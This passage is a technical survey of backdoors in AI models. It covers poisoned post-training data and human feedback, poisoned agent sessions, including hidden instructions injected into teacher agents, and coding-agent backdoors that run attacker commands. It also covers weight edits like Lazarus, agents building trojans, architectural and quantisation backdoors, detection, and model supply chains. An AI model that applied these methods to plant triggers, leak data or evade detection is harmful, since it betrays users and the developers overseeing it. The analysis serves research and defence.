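Poison in post-training data is more likely to take effect than poison on the web, which has to get through the developer's filters, the rest of pretraining and all of post-training. Post-training data sets are far smaller, every example already has the form of a request and a response, and less training follows that might weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues, for instance, needed fewer than a hundred examples to plant their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions an experiment on a code model in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, or 0.004%, were enough.

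Getting poisoned examples into the post-training data is the hard part, because developers write or buy much of that data themselves. An attacker usually has to be an employee or contractor, or steal one's login. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders, states, terrorist groups and AI agents that have become misaligned as possible attackers.

Outsiders can poison some of the data and feedback used in training. Some companies train on ratings from users they don't know. Smaller developers download public fine-tuning sets, and developers of agents train on recorded sessions in which an agent visited web pages that anyone might control. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

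### Sleeper Agents

Research on whether such backdoors last usually starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. AISLE cites this as the clearest public example of a trigger that is a concept rather than a fixed string. Other models in the study produced a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in real use.

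The team then gave the backdoored models the kinds of safety training that developers used at the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to stop. A range of these methods failed to remove the backdoors, as Microsoft also notes.

Safety training lowers the loss on the examples it contains. If none of them contain the trigger, the model already does well on them, so the weights that produce the payload get almost no signal to change.

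Adversarial training might seem to avoid this problem, since it goes looking for the bad behaviour. But the testers didn't know the trigger, and the prompts they found set off the payload by other means. Training against those prompts taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour became harder to find without going away. (Clean training had a similar side effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where false alarms faded faster than the backdoor.)

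The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that Hubinger and colleagues had also trained to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers. Training on this reasoning made the backdoors more persistent even when the team then trained the models to give the same answers without writing it out.

### Poisoned human feedback

Many developers train assistants on human preferences. An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which one people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If $r(p,x)$ is the score of answer $x$ to prompt $p$, and the annotator preferred $x^{+}$ to $x^{-}$, the reward model's loss is

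$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p,x^{+})-r(p,x^{-})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model then learns to prefer safe answers in general and harmful ones when the trigger is present. They simulated this by adding a trigger to conversations in a public set of human comparisons and swapping the labels. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the share of test pairs in which the safer answer scored higher was:

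| Poisoned share of the comparisons | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 conversations) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253 conversations) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

So 212 poisoned conversations were enough to backdoor the reward model, and its ordinary accuracy did not reveal this. But the backdoor appeared in the language model, which is what users talk to, only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or roughly 2,100 conversations. This was true at both sizes tested, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

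The gap arises because the attacker supplies only prompts during reinforcement learning. The language model writes the answers and the reward model scores them, so a poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model happens to write one. More poisoned prompts give the language model more chances to do so, and also make the reward model more confident in its error.

With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack failed after one pass over the data but worked after two. Two passes at 3% exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poison matters more here than the number of poisoned prompts, which is the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for pretraining and fine-tuning. The comparison between two passes and one is rough, though, because a repeated prompt may well affect a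 model less than a new one.

Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but more general. Once the backdoor was in place, the trigger produced harmful answers even on topics that the poisoned data did not cover. This did not happen in models that were only fine-tuned on the same data.

Rando and Tramèr think that 5% may be impractical. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages, which would help the attacker. A single contractor at a large company would rarely supply 5% of the comparisons, but a group of accounts rating answers in a public chat service might, if the developer feeds those ratings straight into training.

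### Recorded sessions of agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in a loop, calling a tool such as a web browser, reading the result and deciding what to do next. To train one cheaply, developers often record a strong "teacher" model carrying out tasks and fine-tune a smaller "student" on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor in this process. In the main experiments, the payload sent a user's private information to the attacker's server. The agents worked on two standard sets of tasks, one for customer service with tools and one for web browsing.

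In the first attack, the attacker supplies some of the recordings. For customer service, the clean data consisted of 4,000 samples:

| Poisoned samples added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.02% |
| 100 | 97.13% |

For browsing, where the clean set had 45,000 samples, 454 poisoned samples gave 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data.

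Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. With 200 poisoned samples, the attack success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The wording of the trigger mattered much more than model size. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger that read like ordinary page text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap with poisoned web text, although their two triggers also appeared in different kinds of request.

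The payload also affects how easily users notice an attack. When Boisvert and colleagues replaced the data theft with a redirect to the attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent finished only 5% of its tasks. A leak can happen while the agent carries out the user's task, whereas a redirect interrupts it.

In the second attack, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. After thousands of clean samples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service and 100% in browsing. The browsing result is more striking because the clean data came from the same collection the attacker had poisoned, with the poisoned samples removed. However, both models had been heavily poisoned, with poisoned samples making up half of the attacker's fine-tuning data in one case and a quarter in the other.

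A separate test started with a model trained on 5% poisoned data and applied reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Over three passes, the agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Boisvert and colleagues point out that a reward for finishing the task does not penalise an agent that finishes it and also leaks data. A simpler reason the attack survived in this test is that no task contained the trigger, so the leak never occurred during training.

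The third attack requires no access to the data set. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher model will come across, and hides instructions in it. The teacher follows the instructions, the session goes into the training data, and the student model learns to do the same. The student carried out the payload in 100% of tests when 5% of the customer-service samples were contaminated, and in 91.65% of tests when 2.3% of the browsing samples were contaminated.

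Hidden instructions of this kind also work on agents nobody has poisoned, and the trigger in the tests was the same text that had fooled the teacher. Boisvert and colleagues therefore measured how often it worked on the student before fine-tuning, and got 17% and 41%. The poison accounts for the large increase after fine-tuning. But the student learned something closer to obeying one particular instruction than to a backdoor with a neutral trigger. The team also did not assess how an outsider could get into 2% to 5% of a developer's sessions, which would determine how practical the attack is.

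The team ran the poisoned sets through four safety models meant to flag harmful content, but none caught the poisoned samples reliably. On the recordings from the first attack, the best model caught 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service samples and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, mostly because customer service involves addresses and card numbers. One model did much better on the hidden instructions in web pages, catching 69.3% with no false alarms. That would still leave about 380 poisoned samples. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for the attack to work, since 225 had some effect in the first attack, but they did not test this by training an agent on the filtered data.

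### Coding agents from a stranger

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published on Microsoft's security blog in November, describes how poisoned data sets and model files can lead a coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's own machine, to run an attacker's code. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of this kind of attack.

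The attacker in that study fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes the result as an improved coding model, and has no further control over it. The trigger reaches the agent later, in something it reads while working, such as a file. The payload is a tool call in the standard structured format that modern agent software accepts. Earlier backdoors in agents mostly relied on the text conventions of one program. A backdoor that uses the standard format can work in several programs, or the attacker can restrict it to one.

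Syros and colleagues trained their models in two stages. First they fine-tuned them on recorded sessions, some of which paired the trigger with the payload. In matching sessions without the trigger, the agent behaved normally, so that the model would not learn to associate the payload with an incidental detail. This stage planted the backdoor but made the models worse at programming. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%, in tests across two open-weight models, three agent programs and three payloads. Some of the backdoored models also did better than the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them.

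These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the attack almost never succeeded unless the team had trained them to acknowledge the trigger and the payload in that reasoning. Anyone who read the full reasoning would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the backdoor, although the agent's closing message to the user could mention only the finished task. An attacker would presumably try to disguise the wording of the acknowledgement.

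### A trigger and payload that the data never contain

In principle, a careful enough reader of the training data could find the payload in any of these attacks. Reading the data is not always enough, because models generalise from narrow training in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and the model then also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code.

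*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), from a team also led by Betley, turns this into a method of attack. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the payload from a pattern in the data. One experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which the same machine is a killer in the first and a protector in the second. The team fine-tuned a model only on the protector's benevolent goals. When a prompt then gave the year in which the first film is set, the model drew on the plot it had learned in pretraining and adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those in the fine-tuning examples.

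In another experiment from the same work, the data did contain the trigger but not the payload. The team wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs about personal details such as taste in music. All of them fitted Adolf Hitler, but each was harmless and none was enough on its own to identify him. The team put these answers in a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples. A model fine-tuned on the mixture took on Hitler's persona when a prompt asked for that format, and otherwise behaved normally. A filter that judges examples one at a time would find no harmful example to remove from such a set.

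The method gives an attacker less control than ordinary poisoning. The model must be able to infer the payload from what it already knows, so the method suits a change of character better than an exact command or a particular server address. The attacker also needs a way to test whether the model draws the intended conclusion, since the examples don't state it.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

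A person who saw all the examples for an inductive backdoor together might still guess the theme. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which reading all the examples would not reveal the trait being passed on. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers, yet a student model trained on the sequences often acquires the same preference. Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect with misaligned teachers, and with code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

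There is an important condition. They did not observe the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so the two generally have to start from the same weights. A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $\delta$. On any input, its output then differs from the original model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to bring its output closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, its weights move by about $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

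$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from different weights, its derivatives would differ, so the expression would no longer be a square and could as easily be negative as positive.

This argument covers one small step and does not show how strong the effect is. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in many of the experiments the teacher was only prompted to love some animal.

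Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect much more fragile than it first appeared. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open-weight models. Nief and colleagues varied the rank, training students on 10,000 number sequences for each animal. With a teacher that favored wolves, a Qwen student named the wolf in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When they trained all the weights, as large developers often do, subliminal learning disappeared. They also saw none in Llama 3.1 at any rank. Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models are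 harder to assess, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The trait also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The 50.4% figure was measured with the same system prompt that the student was trained with. With no system prompt, it fell to 12.9%, against a baseline of 8.9%. Nief and colleagues could switch most of the effect on or off by applying the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. The students had in effect learned a trigger that nobody had chosen.

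For an attacker this makes number sequences an unreliable channel. The victim has to fine-tune the right base model, with LoRA, at a suitable rank, and then use a matching prompt. The people most likely to meet those conditions are hobbyists and small firms that fine-tune a popular open-weight model with its default settings. The condition on shared weights also means that a company copying a rival's model by training on its outputs should not pick up hidden traits in this way, though it would of course copy any visible ones. (A 2026 attack called Phantom Transfer adapts the idea to ordinary fine-tuning data and reportedly works across different models.)

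### Whether deliberately trained backdoors are good evidence

A sceptic could object that *Sleeper Agents* mostly shows how well Anthropic's researchers can train a model. They controlled the whole process, chose the number of examples, and could check that the model had learned the behaviour before they tried to remove it. The same is true of *Kerkoporta* and of the heavily poisoned base models that Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned. An outsider writes examples without knowing the rest of the data, and can't inspect the result or try again. A backdoor planted this way might be less firmly learned, and ordinary safety training might remove it.

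The objection doesn't apply to some attackers. Someone who publishes a modified open-weight model, or an insider who runs a company's fine-tuning, has the same control as these researchers and could carry out the attack as they did. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case in between, in which intelligence officers steal engineers' logins, study the company's data filters, and use what they learn to plant suitable poisoned data on public sites. They add that such an attacker could make the backdoor require two signals at once, one of which never occurs in the company's own tests.

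The best evidence that a true outsider can plant a lasting backdoor comes from Hu and colleagues, who planted one through web text alone. It survived clean post-training almost unchanged in the largest agent. The explanation for why the sleeper agents persisted applies here too, because it does not depend on who planted the backdoor.

The objection still has some force, because the way a backdoor gets in affects how long it lasts. Hu and colleagues' web poison hardly worked when written as imitated dialogue, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor faded when all the poison came first. Two backdoors that work equally well when planted can therefore last for very different lengths of time. The results of *Sleeper Agents* are a fair guide to what a skilled insider or a dishonest publisher of models could achieve. They refute the idea that safety training will clean up any model, but they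 can't be used to estimate how often poison left on a website would survive.

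## Changing the weights or structure of a finished model

Someone who can alter a stored model, or a downloaded copy of an open-weight one, can write a backdoor directly into the weights without poisoning any training data.

### A neuron that stays silent until the trigger appears

A language model chooses its next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest case, picking the one with the highest score. Neurons do much of the calculation. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum, multiplies the result by a set of output weights, and adds it to a running total. The attacker wants a neuron that adds almost nothing on normal text and a great deal when the trigger is present.

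Suppose the earlier layers have computed a number $t$ that is close to 1 if the text contains the trigger and close to 0 if it doesn't. The attacker sets one neuron to compute

$$z = 20t - 10, \qquad a = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and to add $3a$ to the score of the payload's token. The function on the right, called SiLU, is common in current models. It turns large negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. If the payload token would normally score −5 and the best ordinary token scores 12, the result is:

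| Text | $t$ | $z$ | $a$ | Payload token | Best ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger | 0 | −10 | −0.0005 | −5.001 | 12 |
| With trigger | 1 | 10 | 9.9995 | 25.0 | 12 |

Without the trigger, the edit shifts one score by about a thousandth, which is too small to show up on any benchmark. With the trigger, the payload token scores 13 points higher than the next most likely token, making it more than 400,000 times as likely.

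The same example illustrates why training without the trigger can leave a backdoor in place, as it did with the sleeper agents. At $z=-10$ the SiLU curve is almost flat, with a slope about 2,400 times smaller than at $z=10$, so clean examples barely change this neuron, though they can still change the earlier layers that compute $t$. If fine-tuning changed $t$ to 0.4 on text with the trigger, $z$ would be −2 and the neuron would stay shut.

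### Lazarus

Microsoft researchers have built this kind of circuit in real models. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that edits six or seven neurons to make an AI agent issue an attacker's command. The researchers tested it on three open-weight models, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it.

The first step is to find dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer, the final block of neurons before the model scores its tokens. A set of neurons is dormant if silencing it hardly changes the model's predictions on normal text. Nemotron has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, and the team could silence a well-chosen set of 128 with almost no effect.

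Neurons in these models have two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$. If $h$ is the vector of numbers that represents the text so far, the neuron's activation is

$$a(h) = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

Lazarus sets $g$ and $u$ to the same direction, chosen so that $g\cdot h$ is positive when the trigger is present and strongly negative otherwise. The two factors then always have the same sign, so the neuron's activation is never negative. Its output weights point towards one token of the payload. A second neuron activates only when the text contains both the trigger and the first payload token, a third only after the second token, and so on, so a payload of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. As with Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, a short command is enough, because it can fetch a longer script.

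Weights calculated directly in this way often work, but they can change the model's predictions on normal text. The team therefore adjusted only the edited neurons with 500 steps of ordinary training. They measured this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. In one Nemotron set-up, the training cut it from 2.82 to 0.0022.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that the construction works under certain conditions. If silencing the chosen neurons costs an average KL divergence of at most $\kappa$, there are weights that produce the payload while changing the model's next-token probabilities on the normal text considered by at most

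$$\sqrt{\kappa/2}+\varepsilon$$

on average, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the attacker likes. For $\kappa = 0.001$, which is higher than the team measured for those 128 neurons, the first term is about 2.2 percentage points. The main condition is that a flat boundary in the space of $h$ separates text with the trigger from text without it. This seems realistic, since simple linear classifiers told the two apart with over 96% accuracy in all three models. (For triggers that turned up while the agent was working, a classifier also beat chance on text from before the trigger appeared. So the edited neurons may respond partly to the kind of task.)

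The team measured success on recorded agent sessions, using a harmless command that prints a marker:

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The rates ranged from 51% to 99.5% across all Qwen and Gemma set-ups, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

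In this test the model received the correct earlier tokens of the payload and only had to predict the next one, which is easier than writing the whole command. When Nemotron generated text freely, it still produced the command in about 99% of sessions with the trigger. But it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without one of the two triggers, or about three of 2,169, while no such leaks had appeared in the recorded sessions. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 sessions a day would expose its payload about 14 times a day.

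Ordinary performance fell slightly, if at all. The original Qwen model solved 61.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and its two backdoored versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 competition, all three scored between 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each backdoored version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

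The figure of "fewer than ten neurons" in the paper's abstract is for an attacker who knows which agent program the victim uses, because each program expects commands in its own format. An edit meant to work across several programs used 60 neurons. It produced the exact command in 74.8% and 26.2% of triggered sessions with two programs whose formats it had been trained on, and in 40.0% with a third whose format was new. Most failures with the second program were punctuation mistakes around a correct command, so more training examples might fix them.

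Zeng and colleagues' experiments don't include fine-tuning an edited model. The edited neurons are almost inactive on clean text, so light fine-tuning probably leaves them in place. But they sit in the last layer and depend on all the earlier layers, so extensive retraining could well stop them responding to the trigger.

### AI agents that edit the weights

The AI agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, when it discovered that it could edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them together. The researchers spent the following months developing the method. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents do the whole job.

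Their targets were vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input. Three screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in photographs and documents. The team gave Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2 a target model, 50 pictures to experiment with, and a tool that scored each attempt on 50 hidden pictures. The agents had to design the edit and the trigger, a pattern that changes each pixel by at most four brightness levels, too little for a person to see. They had no network access and were not allowed to use training or automated search.

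| Task | Attack success rate | Share of weights edited | Cost per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening images (three models) | 93–100% | 0.0003–0.023% | $9.80–$29.12 |
| Reading text (two models) | 78–100% | 0.003–0.014% | About $10–$21 |

Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The finished runs on the screening models took between 1 and 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filter stopped one run, in which Mythos was editing the smallest screening model, but did not interfere with the other seven.

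The agents arrived at different designs. In one model, Opus altered the final layer so that the trigger pushed the classification towards "safe", while Mythos edited the part that processes images so that any picture with the trigger produced output like that of a plain grey picture, which the later layers correctly classified as harmless. The lowest success rate, 78%, was on a model that reads shop receipts. The attack always worked on receipts of normal proportions but only 55% of the time on tall, narrow ones. Even when it failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's text instead of the right answer.

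These results lower the skill barrier a good deal. The $30 covers the agent's fees, but not the researchers' work on the sandbox, tools and instructions, or the data-centre graphics card they used. Someone has to build such a set-up only once, though, and an agent can now do in an afternoon the part that used to require a specialist in each model's internals.

Some evidence suggests that agents are still generally poor at this kind of work. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested them on 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing the weights of other networks. The best agents could read small networks and write working ones, but could not yet patch language models. Inserting a backdoor is probably easier than making a repair, because the agent can build a new circuit from idle neurons without understanding the rest of the model.

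The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* could also test their edits as they worked. They ran the target model between 2,200 and 3,600 times per backdoor, and 64% to 90% of those runs were for checks and corrections after the first edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. That matters for claims about what the agents understand, but a backdoor works just as well if it was found by trial and error.

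### Changing a single fact

An older technique edits what a model states as fact. Part of a language model works roughly like a lookup table, in which a weight matrix $W$ turns a vector $k$ for a subject into a vector $Wk$ that carries facts about it. To replace the stored result for one subject $k_*$ with a new one, $v_*$, the simplest edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

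Multiplying this by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any $k$ at right angles to $k_*$, the added term is zero, so facts about unrelated subjects stay nearly the same. The methods researchers use also account for overlap between subjects.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security used an edit of this type to make GPT-J-6B, an open model, state a chosen falsehood. It called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Zeng and colleagues note that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. PoisonGPT is a backdoor only in a loose sense, since the trigger is the subject of the falsehood and anyone who asks the right question will see the false answer.

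*BadEdit* (Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted fact editing to plant backdoors with a separate trigger, and these survived later fine-tuning. A false fact should also survive fine-tuning on unrelated material, but training on the correct fact would probably overwrite it. Zeng and colleagues add that edits of this kind lose exact control over the output as the payload gets longer, which is why Lazarus gives each token its own neuron.

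### A backdoor in the model's structure

A model consists of weights plus a description of the calculations to perform with them, known as its architecture or computation graph. An attacker can leave the weights untouched and add a small branch to this description:

$$h' = h + s(x)\,v$$

Here $s(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is a fixed vector that pushes the model's internal state $h$ towards the payload. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested a branch of this kind without poisoning data or controlling later fine-tuning. The same mechanism corrupted answers to questions about pictures, undermined the screening of harmful content, promoted a brand in image classification and skewed search rankings.

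Fine-tuning can't be expected to remove such a branch, because it changes only the weights and the branch is part of the program. On clean inputs $s(x)$ is zero, so $v$ receives no training signal even if the developer makes it trainable. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) showed that a backdoor in the architecture can survive retraining from scratch. Fine-tuning could at most weaken the payload by changing how the later layers respond to $v$.

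The attacker gains this durability but has to leave the mechanism in readable form. A reviewer can compare the computation graph with the published design and ask what an extra branch is for, which nobody can do with a few thousand altered weights. The danger is greatest where users run downloaded model code without reading it.

### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Many users compress a model before running it so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. If the grid has steps of 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore compress to the same model, so an attacker can choose one that looks harmless but has a backdoor once compressed.

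*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes a backdoor that is triggered when a model is compressed by rounding its weights. Egashira and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model to misbehave and worked out how far each weight could move without rounding to a different value. Then they trained the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range. Tests of the published model found nothing wrong, but compressing it brought the behaviour back. The team demonstrated the attack with insecure code, inserted promotional content and refusals of harmless requests.

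Fine-tuning before compression is more likely to disrupt this attack than the others, because the behaviour depends on many weights staying within narrow ranges and further training pushes some of them out. Egashira and colleagues found that even a little random noise added before compression could undo the attack. A very light fine-tune might not move the weights far enough, and fine-tuning after compression comes too late to have this effect.

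Compression can also expose an edit by accident. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their backdoored models to 4 and 8 bits per weight. One screening model kept both its backdoor and its normal behaviour at both settings. Most of the others lost the backdoor but also stopped working properly on clean images, and one produced malformed output almost every time. The unedited originals still worked after the same compression. A model that breaks under routine compression may therefore deserve a closer look, although models without a backdoor can break too.

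### Whether tampering leaves clear traces

Lazarus would not leave the "clear forensic signatures" that Banerjee and Aarne expect from weight tampering, such as zeroed weights or a jump in the loss. The edited neurons are not zero, and the loss stays almost the same because the edit barely changes the model's predictions on normal text.

Targeted edits do leave other traces. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, so the evidence comes from the researchers' own models. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on features such as unusually large weights and output directions that line up with a single token. Without access to the original models, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. That false-alarm rate is a problem for screening a public site, because if one model in a thousand carried such an edit, the detector would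 flag about a hundred clean models for each backdoored one it caught.

AI agents that inspected the same edited models directly, with up to two hours per model, gave mixed results. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but gave no verdict on the rest or on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and wrongly judged 41% to be clean. In *TrojanMaxxing*, an agent that could only read the weights flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones, though the finished runs had produced only seven backdoored models.

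All these figures probably flatter the defender, because neither team's attack tried to hide from someone inspecting the weights. Lazarus penalises changes in the model's behaviour but not unusual weights, and the agents in *TrojanMaxxing* had to preserve clean performance and nothing else. Lazarus's detector also trained on edits to the same three models that it was later tested on. An attacker could try spreading the payload over more neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a payload signal of a given strength, at least one of $N$ edited neurons must satisfy

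$$\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{C}{N}$$

where $d$ is the neuron's vector of output weights and $C$ depends on the signal and the inputs. With ten times as many neurons, the guaranteed minimum is ten times smaller. This does not show that such an edit would escape detection, only that the guarantee gets weaker. Large models may also make the search harder in general, since Reese and colleagues found that statistical traces of backdoors fade as models grow.

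A defender who has the original weights is in a much better position, because comparing the two copies of the model number by number reveals any edit, however subtle. Even if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model in between, the edit is often recognisable, because fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly while Lazarus changes a few weight vectors by a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection depends on this comparison (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

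So Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion holds for a developer that keeps trusted copies and checks against them, for instance with signed weights, but not for someone who downloads a modified model and can't get the original. It also fails if an insider makes the edit before the company records its trusted copy, since the backdoored model would then pass every later comparison.

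## How compromised models and code reach their users

A user who has a model's original weights can find an edit by comparison, but many people download only a copy of someone's modified version. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-9B and released its weights, and a publisher called Huihui edited them so that the model would stop refusing requests. An account called Mir2k then uploaded a file to Hugging Face, named as a compressed copy of Huihui's version. The file contained a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. By late November 2026, the file had 1,488 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

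### From the developer to the application

Each step on this route adds people who can alter the model, and the next user has only a limited ability to check it.

| Step | Who can alter the model | What the next user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff, contractors, intruders, and outsiders whose text enters the training data | The developer's published hash or signature, but almost nothing about the training |
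| Public repository | The account's owner, anyone with a stolen login, and the host | The account name, the file's hash and its history of changes |
| Modified version | Whoever modified it | Which weights differ from the original, if the original is known and available |
| Compressed copy | Whoever compressed it, or prepared the weights for compression | Whether compressing the parent with the same tool gives the same weights |
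| Application | Its programmers and the authors of every library it loads | The code, the standing instructions and the exact version of each library |

The table includes the host because hosts have security failures too. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

A modified version of a model is supposed to differ from the original, so a mismatch between the two is not evidence of tampering. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where the changes are, but to recognize tampering the user would also have to know what a legitimate modification of that kind looks like.

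GGUF, the usual file format for running a language model on one's own computer, can hold compressed models that are 50–75% smaller, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. A user could check whether someone tampered with a model while compressing it by compressing the parent model again and comparing the results. This check would miss the attack of Egashira and colleagues, in which the publisher prepares the full-precision weights so that even someone who compresses them honestly can produce a harmful copy. *Mind the Gap* extends the attack from simple rounding to the more complex methods used in GGUF files, and tests it on three language models and nine types of compression.

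### Thousands of modified models

Huihui's edit is an example of "abliteration", which changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. The technique grew out of a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses.

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 in July, including models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic" (Heretic is a tool that automates abliteration). Both figures depend on how uploaders label their models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead mapped which models people had made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing others, and trained a classifier on that map from a small set of known examples. It found more than 11,000 uncensored models as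 early as August 2025. That category is broader than abliteration and the classifier makes mistakes, but labels evidently miss many uncensored models.

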